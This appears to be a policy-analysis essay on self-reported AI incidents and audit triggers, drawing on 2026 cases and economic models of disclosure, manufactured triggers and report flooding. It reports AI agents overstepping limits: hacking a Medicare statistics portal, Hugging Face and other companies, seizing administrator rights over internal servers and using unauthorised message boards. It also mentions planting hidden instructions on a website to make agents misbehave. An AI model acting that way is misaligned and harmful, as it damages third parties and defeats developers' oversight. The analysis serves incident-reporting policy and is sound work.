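The Australian case is the best documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

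After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a review of past training and testing, during which it found the breach. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The email offered a briefing and described a "security vulnerability" that a model had "identified". The agency's staff opened it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the government was responsible for some of the total delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", but also said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed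 the breach.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company delayed because it wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone, Information Age reports. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff also thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon accepted that neither reason was good enough.

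Wanting to gather facts could justify waiting a few days, since a false alarm wastes everyone's time, but it is a much less convincing reason to wait four weeks. Services Australia confirmed on September 15 that the flaw was real, so the portal had apparently been open to the same attack the whole time. The second explanation shows how a classification can unintentionally slow a report. An email about a vulnerability went into the queue with every other tip from the public, which probably wouldn't have happened if it had begun by saying that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system.

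Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, which counts against the idea that OpenAI meant to hide it. The company has since changed its practice and says it will notify the affected party even before it understands what happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. When another agent hacked a New South Wales government system in the autumn, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time alarms. If that is right, better monitoring cut the time to discovery from weeks to hours, and a change of policy did the same for the time to disclosure.

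#### Anthropic and Google

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came from discovering the incidents late. The company notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations within three days of identifying the incidents. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic says that it and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and that neither knew the machines were connected. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic reported a fourth incident after its July account.

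Irregular told Google about the May break-ins at the end of July, so Google may not have known about them until then. Google then said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, a spokesperson said the company had notified authorities but did not say when or which ones.

Other developers had similar incidents and made them public. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* explains that Irregular's test environments were also involved in incidents at Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI published a notice on August 4 saying that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let models reach the internet, and Meta confirmed its own case around the same time. Google could therefore see that three competitors had gone public about problems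 with the same evaluator. It may have thought its own case was milder because its model stopped. But a reporting rule that lets each company judge how serious its own incident was will produce such differences.

Google probably learned about its own incident because two competitors had reported theirs. OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic contacted Irregular on July 27, and Irregular alerted Google a few days later.

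### The economics of self-reporting

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies when the owner of a project will honestly report poor earnings to an investor. Only the owner can see what the project earned, and the investor has to pay to check. The two agree in advance which reports will lead to a check. Townsend showed that the owner must pay the investor the same amount after every unchecked report, because otherwise the owner would always give the unchecked report with the smallest payment. The owner can pay less only after a report that the investor checks. This resembles an ordinary loan, where a borrower has to let the lender inspect the books only when claiming to be unable to repay in full.

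The investor should check the claims that the owner would profit from faking, which in Townsend's model are claims of bad news. A developer whose incident reports lead to audits has the opposite incentive, because it benefits from claiming that nothing happened. Under most current rules, that claim triggers no check. Townsend also found that checking at random can cost less than always checking certain reports, which is one reason to consider standing audits.

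In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) proposed getting violators to turn themselves in by setting the penalty for reporting no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the authorities catch 30% of violators who stay silent. Silence then costs $300,000 on average, so a violator who cares only about money will report if the penalty for reporting is $300,000 or less. At exactly $300,000, violators expect to pay as much as before, so the policy doesn't weaken deterrence. The authorities also save the money they would have spent investigating people who now come forward.

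In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a report settles the matter. When a report triggers an audit, it is the start of a new expense. The extension below adds that expense. It is only an illustration and does not appear in their paper. Suppose Larch knows that one of its models has escaped and is deciding whether to report it. Four quantities matter:

- r is the penalty Larch pays if it reports.
- a is what the resulting audit costs Larch.
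- p is the probability that somebody else exposes the escape if Larch stays silent.
- F is the fine for having stayed silent.

If Larch reports, it pays r + a for certain. If it stays silent and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays the fine and gets the audit anyway, which comes to F + a. The average cost of silence is therefore p(F + a), and reporting pays if:

r + a ≤ p(F + a)

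Suppose there is no penalty for reporting, and the audit and the fine each cost $1 million. These are realistic amounts for a moderate audit and for a breach of California's SB 53, which caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Reporting then costs Larch $1 million, while silence has an expected cost of p × $2 million, where p is the chance that someone else will expose the escape. Larch should therefore report only if p is at least 0.5.

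The result depends heavily on how the audit compares with the fine. With r = 0 in each case:

| Cost of audit (a) | Fine for silence (F) | Chance of exposure at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $1 million | $9 million | 10% |
| $10 million | $1 million | 91% |

The last row may be the most realistic for a frontier developer. Besides paying the auditor's fee, the developer has to spend staff time on the audit, and it risks a delayed release and the discovery of other problems.

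Kaplow and Shavell's penalty no longer works once the cost of the audit is included. If the audit and the fine again cost $1 million each, and the chance of exposure is 30%, silence costs Larch $600,000 on average. Reporting costs $1.3 million with their $300,000 penalty and $1 million with no penalty. The state would have to pay Larch $400,000 to make an honest report worthwhile.

Not looking can be even cheaper than staying silent. Suppose the law fines a company only if it knew about an event and hid it. If Larch never reads its transcripts and somebody else exposes the escape, Larch pays for the audit but no fine. With a 30% chance of exposure, that costs $300,000 on average, half as much as knowing and staying silent. A law that punishes concealment harshly but doesn't require monitoring therefore gives developers more reason not to look.

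If the audit will happen anyway, for example because it follows a fixed schedule, Larch pays a whether or not it reports. So a drops out of the comparison, and reporting costs Larch no more than silence if r ≤ pF, which is Kaplow and Shavell's original condition. If there is no penalty for reporting, this condition holds however small p is.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula would probably have predicted silence in two of the 2026 cases. Australia's government was considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related security incidents but didn't have one yet, so the fine under such a regime was zero. The chance of exposure also seems to have been low, as Kwon conceded. OpenAI reported anyway, though late. Anthropic published its incidents although the two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. Both companies must have cared about something besides r, a, p and F.

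Reputation may give a developer a reason to disclose. A company that discloses a problem itself usually looks better than one that a newspaper catches hiding it, and its staff, customers and investors may value candour for its own sake. But reputation can also favour silence. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia led to a government taskforce, a public apology and a hostile hearing. Google had seven quiet weeks, then some unflattering articles. It isn't obvious from outside which company did better, and executives elsewhere will have watched both cases.

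The formula also models reporting as a one-time choice. In practice, Larch can prepare a report, wait to see whether anyone notices, and file it the same day if a journalist calls. Waiting is often better for the company than either reporting at once or never reporting, which makes delay harder to prevent than outright concealment.

The chance of exposure, p, also varies. It rises when a victim keeps good logs, when employees are willing to talk, and when other developers investigate the same contractor. Google's chance of exposure was presumably higher in August than in June, because other developers had by then published their incidents involving Irregular. A developer may also misjudge p. The people who decide whether to report may not face the same consequences as the company. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch might stay silent even when the company would be better off reporting.

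### Self-reporting to the US Environmental Protection Agency

Environmental regulation provides some evidence on how companies respond to lower penalties for reporting. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an "Audit Policy", where "audit" means a company's review of itself. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, although the agency may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. In the formula, r is close to zero, and a is small because a disclosure doesn't automatically bring in an outside auditor. The formula therefore predicts that companies will report even when they are unlikely to get caught.

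Many companies did report violations, but mostly minor ones. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through its usual enforcement. The self-reported violations were more likely to involve a failure to file or keep the right paperwork, and less likely to involve actual pollution.

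One explanation is that companies confess to small violations and hide the big ones. Admitting to a missing form has few consequences, but admitting to a toxic leak may bring a clean-up bill, lawsuits and angry neighbours, which the formula omits and the EPA can't waive. The comparison can't establish this explanation, because nobody has a full list of the violations that companies never disclosed. Minor violations may also be more common, and EPA inspectors presumably look for serious ones, which would make the agency's own cases look worse than average.

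The threat of detection also seems to matter. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been the target of enforcement. The formula predicts this if recent enforcement makes a company think p is high. The finding also suggests that leniency works best alongside inspections.

In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. They also found that regulators shifted inspections away from these facilities, and concluded that the improvement justified this. Because the companies chose whether to disclose, some of the difference may reflect which companies came forward rather than the effect of disclosure.

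These findings are compatible with Pfaff and Sanchirico's, since a company could confess to paperwork violations, improve its procedures and still conceal something worse. An AI regulator should expect less encouraging results from incident-triggered audits than the EPA's. The most important reason is that companies that disclosed violations to the EPA could expect fewer inspections, whereas a developer that reports an incident would face more scrutiny. The EPA also oversees many thousands of facilities and has its own inspectors, so violators faced some risk of detection even if they didn't report. A frontier developer whose incident stays on its own machines may face almost no risk of detection.

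### Volkswagen and outside measurement

The formula assumes that a company's silence can fail, and the Volkswagen emissions scandal shows one way this happens. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an emissions test. According to the EPA, the software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Regulators tested the cars on laboratory rollers, using a standard driving pattern that Volkswagen knew in advance. The cars passed for years, so nothing triggered an investigation.

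The first strong evidence came from a research non-profit that wasn't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, and expected the American versions to prove it. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In the results, published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

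Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions explained the results, and in December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that the problem remained. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, more than a year after the road tests, when regulators had made clear that they wouldn't approve the 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

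The engineers could measure the exhaust because the cars were on public sale. Outsiders can likewise test a released AI model, and they can study the traces that agents leave on other people's systems, as the Nightingale Collective did with the wiki. They have no equivalent way to check a model that a developer uses only internally. The regulators finally got the admission by threatening to block next year's cars. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so a state official with similar suspicions would have less leverage.

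## What is a manufactured trigger, and who gains from one?

Unlike Volkswagen, which wanted investigators to stay away, an AI developer may sometimes want an audit. Whether it has manufactured the trigger depends on the developer's purpose. Some cases are hard to judge, mostly because honest and dishonest developers can do the same thing for different reasons.

### Hard cases

During a test, one of Larch's models sends a single request to a public weather site that the test environment should have blocked. Larch exaggerates this real event by reporting it as a loss of control that could have led to a catastrophe. Larch's staff manufactured the trigger if they knew the event was trivial and wanted an auditor to come, but they made a mistake if they were sincerely alarmed. If the rule requires a report of every unauthorised connection, reporting this one without exaggeration is compliance.

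Suppose Larch discovers a serious escape in March and has 15 days to report it, but waits until June so it can tidy up its systems first. The trigger is suppressed because it fired late, and manufactured because Larch chose the date for its own benefit. A milder case is harder to judge. If Larch reports on day 14 because the newspapers are busy with an election, the trigger still meets the definition of manufactured, since Larch timed the report for a purpose other than the truth. But Larch also met the deadline, and a regulator who wanted the report sooner should have set a shorter one.

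Staging a failure doesn't by itself make it a manufactured trigger, since safety teams stage failures to learn from them. But if Larch's researchers provoke an escape in an honest test and its executives then report it as spontaneous, the executives have manufactured a trigger.

An honest report isn't a manufactured trigger just because it also helps the reporter. OpenAI's July 2026 statement about Hugging Face advertised, in a way, how good its models were at hacking, but the breach was real and the victim had already announced it. A company shouldn't have to suffer from a report to prove its sincerity. A more useful test is whether the developer would have sent the same report, in the same words and on the same day, if it had nothing to gain.

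### Why intent is hard to prove

That question is about people's reasons, and several people usually contribute to a report. Larch's head of security may approve the report to warn other companies, its lawyers to meet a deadline, and its finance director to get the bad news out before a share sale.

Financial regulators have also had trouble proving manipulation when motives are mixed. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, lost a manipulation case at trial in 2018. Liman, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *District Court Rules That Where Bids Have an Underlying Legitimate Economic Rationale*, explain that an intent to affect prices wasn't enough to prove manipulation, because the defendants' bids also made economic sense. Commodities law doesn't govern AI incident reports, but a developer could offer a similar defence. The developer's defence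 might be stronger, since the law often requires the report in dispute.

Someone can also manufacture a trigger without lying. The best-known example comes from credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against a company's failure to pay its debts. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if there is a "credit event", such as a missed payment. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) describes how Hovnanian, an American real estate company, agreed as part of a refinancing deal to miss an interest payment on bonds that one of its own subsidiaries would hold. Everyone else would get their money. The default would have been real and almost harmless, but it would probably have forced the swap sellers to pay the buyers.

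Some of the sellers sued, alleging market manipulation. In April 2018 the CFTC's *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* warned that such arrangements "may constitute market manipulation". A BloombergQuint columnist would have said the deal wasn't manipulation, and had once described a similar one as a way to turn an abstract bet into a loan that a company needed (*When Cleverness Becomes Manipulation*). The parties settled, Hovnanian no longer had to miss the payment, and no credit event followed, so the court never ruled on whether the deal was manipulation.

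ISDA (2019), the trade association that writes the standard terms, then launched a protocol for adding a new test to existing contracts. Under the test, a missed payment counts only if it results from, or causes, a decline in the company's financial condition. Intent is not part of the test. More than 1,300 market participants signed up, according to Clifford Chance. Applying the test still requires judgement, and Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol* warns that it may add "subjectivity and uncertainty".

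An AI rule could apply this idea by counting an escape only if it revealed a weakness in the controls that a developer uses for real work. Larch's staged escape would then not count, because the hole existed only in an environment that its staff had built for the purpose. But a developer could use the same rule to suppress a real trigger, by claiming that a contractor had misconfigured one test environment and that the escape revealed nothing about its normal controls.

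### Why a developer might want an audit

An audit costs money and may uncover problems, so Larch needs a good reason to bring one on itself.

One reason to manufacture a trigger is to control the date and subject of an audit. A review that follows an incident usually starts with that incident, so if Larch stages one, it knows roughly when the auditor will arrive and what the auditor will ask about. Auditors are also scarce, and one who spends the spring on a staged escape may have no time for the internal systems that Larch doesn't want examined. But this works only if the auditor stays on the subject, and an auditor with the right to follow up on anything could move from the escape to the internal systems. Larch also couldn't use a staged incident to avoid a standing audit, such as the annual one in Illinois.

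Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, simulates a market of 50 AI companies and 50 auditors in which each company sees how good its auditor is before deciding how safely to behave. Some companies behave safely only when the auditor is good, so good auditors find little unsafe behaviour to catch. If the government pays auditors mainly for catching it, good auditors stop investing in better methods. Bova recommends rewarding auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. The model assumes that companies can foresee the quality of their audits, not the timing, but a manufactured trigger would give a real company similar foresight.

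Larch might also want a clean finding just before a release, a share sale or a vote on new legislation. This makes sense if investors or legislators trust a recent audit, and trust it more when the company doesn't seem to have asked for it. But Larch could commission an audit without announcing that a model had escaped. Even a limited audit takes weeks or months, so Larch would have to stage the event well in advance and hope that the auditor finished on time. The motive is plausible mainly for an event that is serious enough to satisfy the rule but sounds minor to outsiders.

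If regulators are lenient with companies that report themselves, Larch could report a series of small incidents to build a reputation for candour, and rely on it when a large one comes to light. For this to work, small reports must do Larch little harm, and the regulator's goodwill must carry over from one event to the next. The companies that disclosed mostly minor violations to the EPA may have hoped for something like this, though honest companies could have produced the same pattern. A regulator can weaken the motive by limiting leniency to the reported event. A long list of incidents may also make Larch look careless.

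A developer could also manufacture a trigger to slow its rivals, if the trigger binds them too. Suppose several developers agree that if any of them reports a loss of control, all of them will pause large training runs for three months. Larch is rebuilding a data centre and couldn't start a large run in that time anyway, while Alder, its main rival, is halfway through one. An escape at Larch would delay Alder by three months and barely affect Larch.

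This motive exists only if the pause is binding, hurts the rival more, and starts on one party's word. None of the laws described earlier contains such a clause. Larch would also have to admit a failure in public, and Alder would have strong reason to investigate, so the chance of exposure would be unusually high. The objection is a good one for now, but it would weaken if developers or governments began to sign conditional pause agreements, because those agreements would create the motive.

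Finally, a developer might want to send an auditor so many reports that the serious ones get lost. Unlike the other motives, this one doesn't require Larch to stage anything, since any large company has plenty of trivial incidents to report.

### Rivals, staff and outsiders

Other people can manufacture a trigger too. Under the federal bill, which would accept reports from the public, Alder could submit a stream of poorly supported allegations about Larch. It could also arrange a real event, for example by planting hidden instructions on its own website that cause Larch's agents to misbehave there, and then report an attack. This would resemble the Hovnanian deal, in which the event would have been real but arranged for the payout. An investor who had bet against Larch's shares would have much the same motive.

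An employee might exaggerate an incident to delay a launch or get back at a manager. A campaign group might do so to win support for a law. A foreign government might want an inspection because of what the inspectors would see, which is one reason some arms-control treaties have rules against abusive requests.

Unlike the developer, outsiders can't edit the developer's records to match their story. If Alder invents an attack, Larch's logs should contradict it. But the regulator would then have to trust the logs of the company under suspicion.

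A rival's report may still be true. If Alder finds evidence that Larch's agents broke into a hospital and reports it only to embarrass Larch, the report is honest even though it also helps Alder. A regulator who ignored reports from competitors would lose some of its best-informed outside sources.

### Flooding and "crying wolf"

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains how too many reports can be as useless as none. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. In Takáts's model, the government fines a bank if it prosecutes a case of laundering that the bank didn't report, but there is no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. The reports are also short, so the bank can't convey exactly how suspicious each transaction looked.

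Suppose 10% of transactions are money laundering and the bank's checks are right 90% of the time. (These figures are illustrative, and real laundering is presumably much rarer.) If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, half of its reports will concern real laundering, compared with about 1.2% of the transactions it leaves out, so investigators know where to look. If the bank reports everything, only 10% of its reports will concern laundering, and investigators would do equally well by picking transactions at random.

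A bank has reason to report even an innocent-looking transaction if the expected fine for leaving it out exceeds the cost of the report. In the model, this happens when:

F > c / (β × I)

Here F is the fine, c is the cost of a report, β is the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering, and I is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering. In the example, β is about 1.2%. If a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $164,000.

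Higher fines therefore help at first, because they make the bank monitor its customers and report the suspicious ones. Beyond a certain point, higher fines make things worse, and prosecutions fall back to the level they would have had without any reports. Takáts recommends moderate fines and possibly a fee for each report, so that banks take into account the attention each report uses up.

American data fit the model reasonably well. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year on average between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. FinCEN, the government office that receives the reports, raised its total fines for failures to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether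 the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

This is a comparison of national trends, so it can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after September 11, 2001. Prosecutions also began to fall before FinCEN issued its first fines, although other money laundering penalties had been rising since 1996.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared the change in banks' reports after on-site inspections with the trend at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure will produce useful reports.

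The banks in Takáts's model flood the government with reports because they fear fines. A developer that floods an office on purpose has a different motive, but the office has the same problem. Suppose it can investigate 20 reports a year, and 10 serious events occur each year. If it receives 20 reports, including all 10 serious ones, it reaches every serious event. If it receives 200 and can't tell them apart, it has to choose 20 at random. It would then reach one serious event a year on average, and none in about a third of years.

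How well a flood of reports works depends on whether the office can tell serious reports from trivial ones. If a quick reading let it discard 90% of the trivial reports and none of the serious ones, it would have 29 left and could expect to reach about seven of the ten serious ones. A flood from one developer would also be easy to notice, because there are only a few frontier developers, whereas thousands of banks file suspicious activity reports. If Larch sent 180 of the 200 reports, the office might well investigate Larch.

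But a flood of reports isn't proof of bad faith. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, citing Axios, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. OpenAI expected its own review to take months. If both companies forwarded every case to an office that could handle only 20, they would overwhelm it without meaning to. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also warn that setting reporting thresholds too low can inundate the system with reports. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so even in a healthy system, most reports may concern harmless events.

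### When does manufacturing a trigger pay?

The condition below is an illustration, like the earlier one for self-reporting. Four quantities matter:

- b is the benefit that Larch expects from the manufactured trigger.
- a is what the resulting audit costs Larch.
- q is the probability that somebody exposes the manufacture.
- G is the penalty for it.

Manufacturing pays if:

b > a + qG

Suppose the benefit is $5 million, the audit costs $1 million and the penalty is $10 million. Larch gains $4 million after paying for the audit, so the expected penalty has to reach $4 million to deter it. That requires a 40% chance of exposure.

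A 40% chance of exposure would be high for an offence that depends on intent. It may be realistic for a staged escape, which needs several people and leaves files behind, but not for an exaggerated report, where the only evidence may be what the writer believed. If the chance were 10%, the penalty would have to be $40 million to deter Larch. California's SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. At that level, even certain exposure wouldn't deter Larch, since it would pay $2 million in total for a benefit of $5 million.

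A quick, inexpensive audit makes an honest developer more willing to report an incident, but it also makes inventing one easier. A regulator who wants to discourage only invented incidents has to change something other than the burden of the audit, such as the benefit a developer gets from triggering it. If the auditor chooses the date and scope, for example, Larch can't gain much by trying to influence either.

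### Has an AI developer done this?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer staging or inventing an incident to trigger an audit. A limited search of news coverage can't rule one out, and a successful attempt would look like an honest report. Developers have also had little to gain so far, because few rules start an audit when a developer reports something. For now, the risk is inferred from incentives and from other industries.

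Developers have often faced a related accusation, that they exaggerate danger for commercial or political gain. For *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, VandeHei (2026) interviewed Uljan Sharka, the head of Domyn, which the EU picked to build an open-source frontier model. Sharka accused OpenAI and Anthropic of faking "autonomous" agents to prop up their valuations before going public, and to buy time while their technology caught up with their promises. He based this on his own experience building AI systems. He competes with both companies and hasn't seen their private models or tests, and they insist that their fears are real.

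Part of the accusation is also hard to test because it can explain both an early share sale and a late one, so neither gives it much support. On September 12, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its share offering. The delay seems to count against the idea that the company was spreading alarm to sell shares, but it fits the idea that the company was buying time.

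In *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, Hussain (2026) relays a claim from a *New York Post* investigation that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerated incidents to get rules that would burden future competitors. Hussain argues that the order of the disclosures in July suggests a planned publicity campaign. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. One of the critics Hussain cites thought the Hugging Face breach looked like a failure to secure a test environment, which would suggest negligence by OpenAI rather than planning.

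Hugging Face found the breach first, which is also evidence against staging. A company that staged an attack for publicity would have had to rely on its victim to notice it. OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit a publicity campaign either. It kept quiet about the wiki, and it reported the Medicare breach to a mailbox for tips from the public, even though that breach was far more alarming than most incidents.

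The charge of exaggeration is more reasonable. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" for models pursuing a task they had been given. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, many news organisations had used the word "rogue". Her objection matters for audit triggers because "loss of control" is also a legal category in some rules, and a developer could describe an event dramatically or plainly depending on whether it wants attention. But the event was serious under either description, because agents broke into a real company's systems.

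AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a blog post from October, argues more generally that developers benefit from public fear. One of its examples is a false tip about an unsolved murder, which an Anthropic model submitted to a website during a test and which ended up in a spam filter. The post is right that many incidents have done little damage, but a developer benefiting from an incident isn't evidence that it arranged the incident. The post's argument also conflicts with its criticism of OpenAI for taking 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, since a company that profited from panic would have had no reason to wait.

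### Is suppression the larger problem?

The known cases from 2026 are nearly all late or missing reports. This doesn't prove that manufactured reports are rarer, since late ones are easier to recognise, but companies in other industries have also avoided reporting problems. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that denied that defects existed or were related to safety, including one that later recalled cars for the exact problems the regulator had identified. Some US states didn't require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

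The weaknesses in escalation rules described earlier also lead mainly to missed incidents. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado don't identify a comparable set of weaknesses that would cause false alarms, but they weren't looking for deliberate abuse.

Rules against manufactured triggers can also make suppression worse. Wei and Heim find that people and companies often give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. A developer that might face a large penalty for exaggeration has a similar reason to keep quiet, particularly in the first few days, when it doesn't yet know how serious the incident is.

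The earlier formula for self-reporting gives a rough estimate of the effect. When the audit and the fine for silence each cost Larch $1 million, an honest report pays if the chance of exposure is at least 50%. If there is also a $10 million penalty for manufactured triggers, and an honest reporter has a 5% chance of wrongly receiving it, the expected cost of reporting rises by $500,000. This raises the required chance of exposure to 75%. A $500,000 reporting fee, which is much larger than the one Takáts suggests, would have the same effect.

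An unnecessary audit wastes perhaps a million dollars and a few months of an auditor's time, while a suppressed trigger can leave a dangerous system running. It therefore makes sense to tolerate some manufactured triggers and reserve the heaviest penalties for invented events and knowing lies, since an honest reporter is unlikely to be accused of either. Flooding is harder to tolerate, because enough trivial reports can hide a serious event almost as effectively as not reporting it.

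## How can a self-reported incident be checked?

When a developer reports an incident, someone has to check whether the event happened and whether the report is accurate and complete. The same investigation can reveal either exaggeration or understatement, since both should conflict with good records. Investigators can't check an event that nobody has reported, although they may come across one while investigating something else.

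The fullest public example so far is an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders examine some of its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who was under contract to METR. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The newsletter Platformer noted that OpenAI had granted access voluntarily.

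### The order of the checks

A thorough check has eight steps:

1. Preserve the evidence before anyone interprets it. This includes logs, messages and a copy of the model.
2. Fix the period and the systems in scope, and let the investigators widen both if the evidence leads elsewhere.
3. Obtain the raw records instead of a summary, and test whether the set is complete.
4. Compare them with records that other people hold, such as a victim or a cloud provider.
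5. Interview staff, including those who saw the first alerts.
6. Rerun the model in similar conditions, where this is possible and safe.
7. Test rival explanations, including that the developer staged or overstated the event.
8. State what the investigators could not check.

Preserving the evidence comes first because people who have settled on an explanation tend to keep only what is relevant to it. If Larch's engineers decide on the first day that an escape was a network fault, they may save the network logs and let the model's transcripts expire. Interviews work better after the investigators have read the records and can ask about particular entries.

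### Who chose the period and the questions?

OpenAI set the period for the METR investigation as June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test itself contributed.

According to OpenAI, the period began when agents first gained administrator rights over an internal server and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The end date has outside support because Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on July 13, which is consistent with the transcripts. Only OpenAI's account supports the start date, and checking for an earlier takeover was out of scope. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since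 May and continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. The investigators could not examine the message board use or the later compromises.

The investigation's scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how OpenAI's staff handled the alert of June 27 or the server takeover that staff found on July 5, and they didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. These are serious omissions for a regulator interested in audit triggers, because we learn a lot about what the agents did but very little about how OpenAI detected, classified and reported it.

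A less honest developer could exploit the same arrangement. If Larch could choose the period covered by an investigation of its own escape, it could start that period the day after its managers first heard about the problem.

### Preserving the evidence

OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that agents made large changes to the record, but think it unlikely because earlier attempts to delete messages had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

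An earlier copy would have removed most of the doubt. OpenAI didn't know about Hugging Face on July 13, but it had known since July 5 that agents had taken over an internal server. A rule requiring a developer to make regular protected copies after any such takeover would have applied before the message board existed.

Some evidence disappeared without anyone trying to hide it. When an agent's working environment restarted, the transcript lost its most recent part. The investigators estimated that this removed about 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board.

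### Getting the raw records

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began on the evening of July 29 with about 80 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

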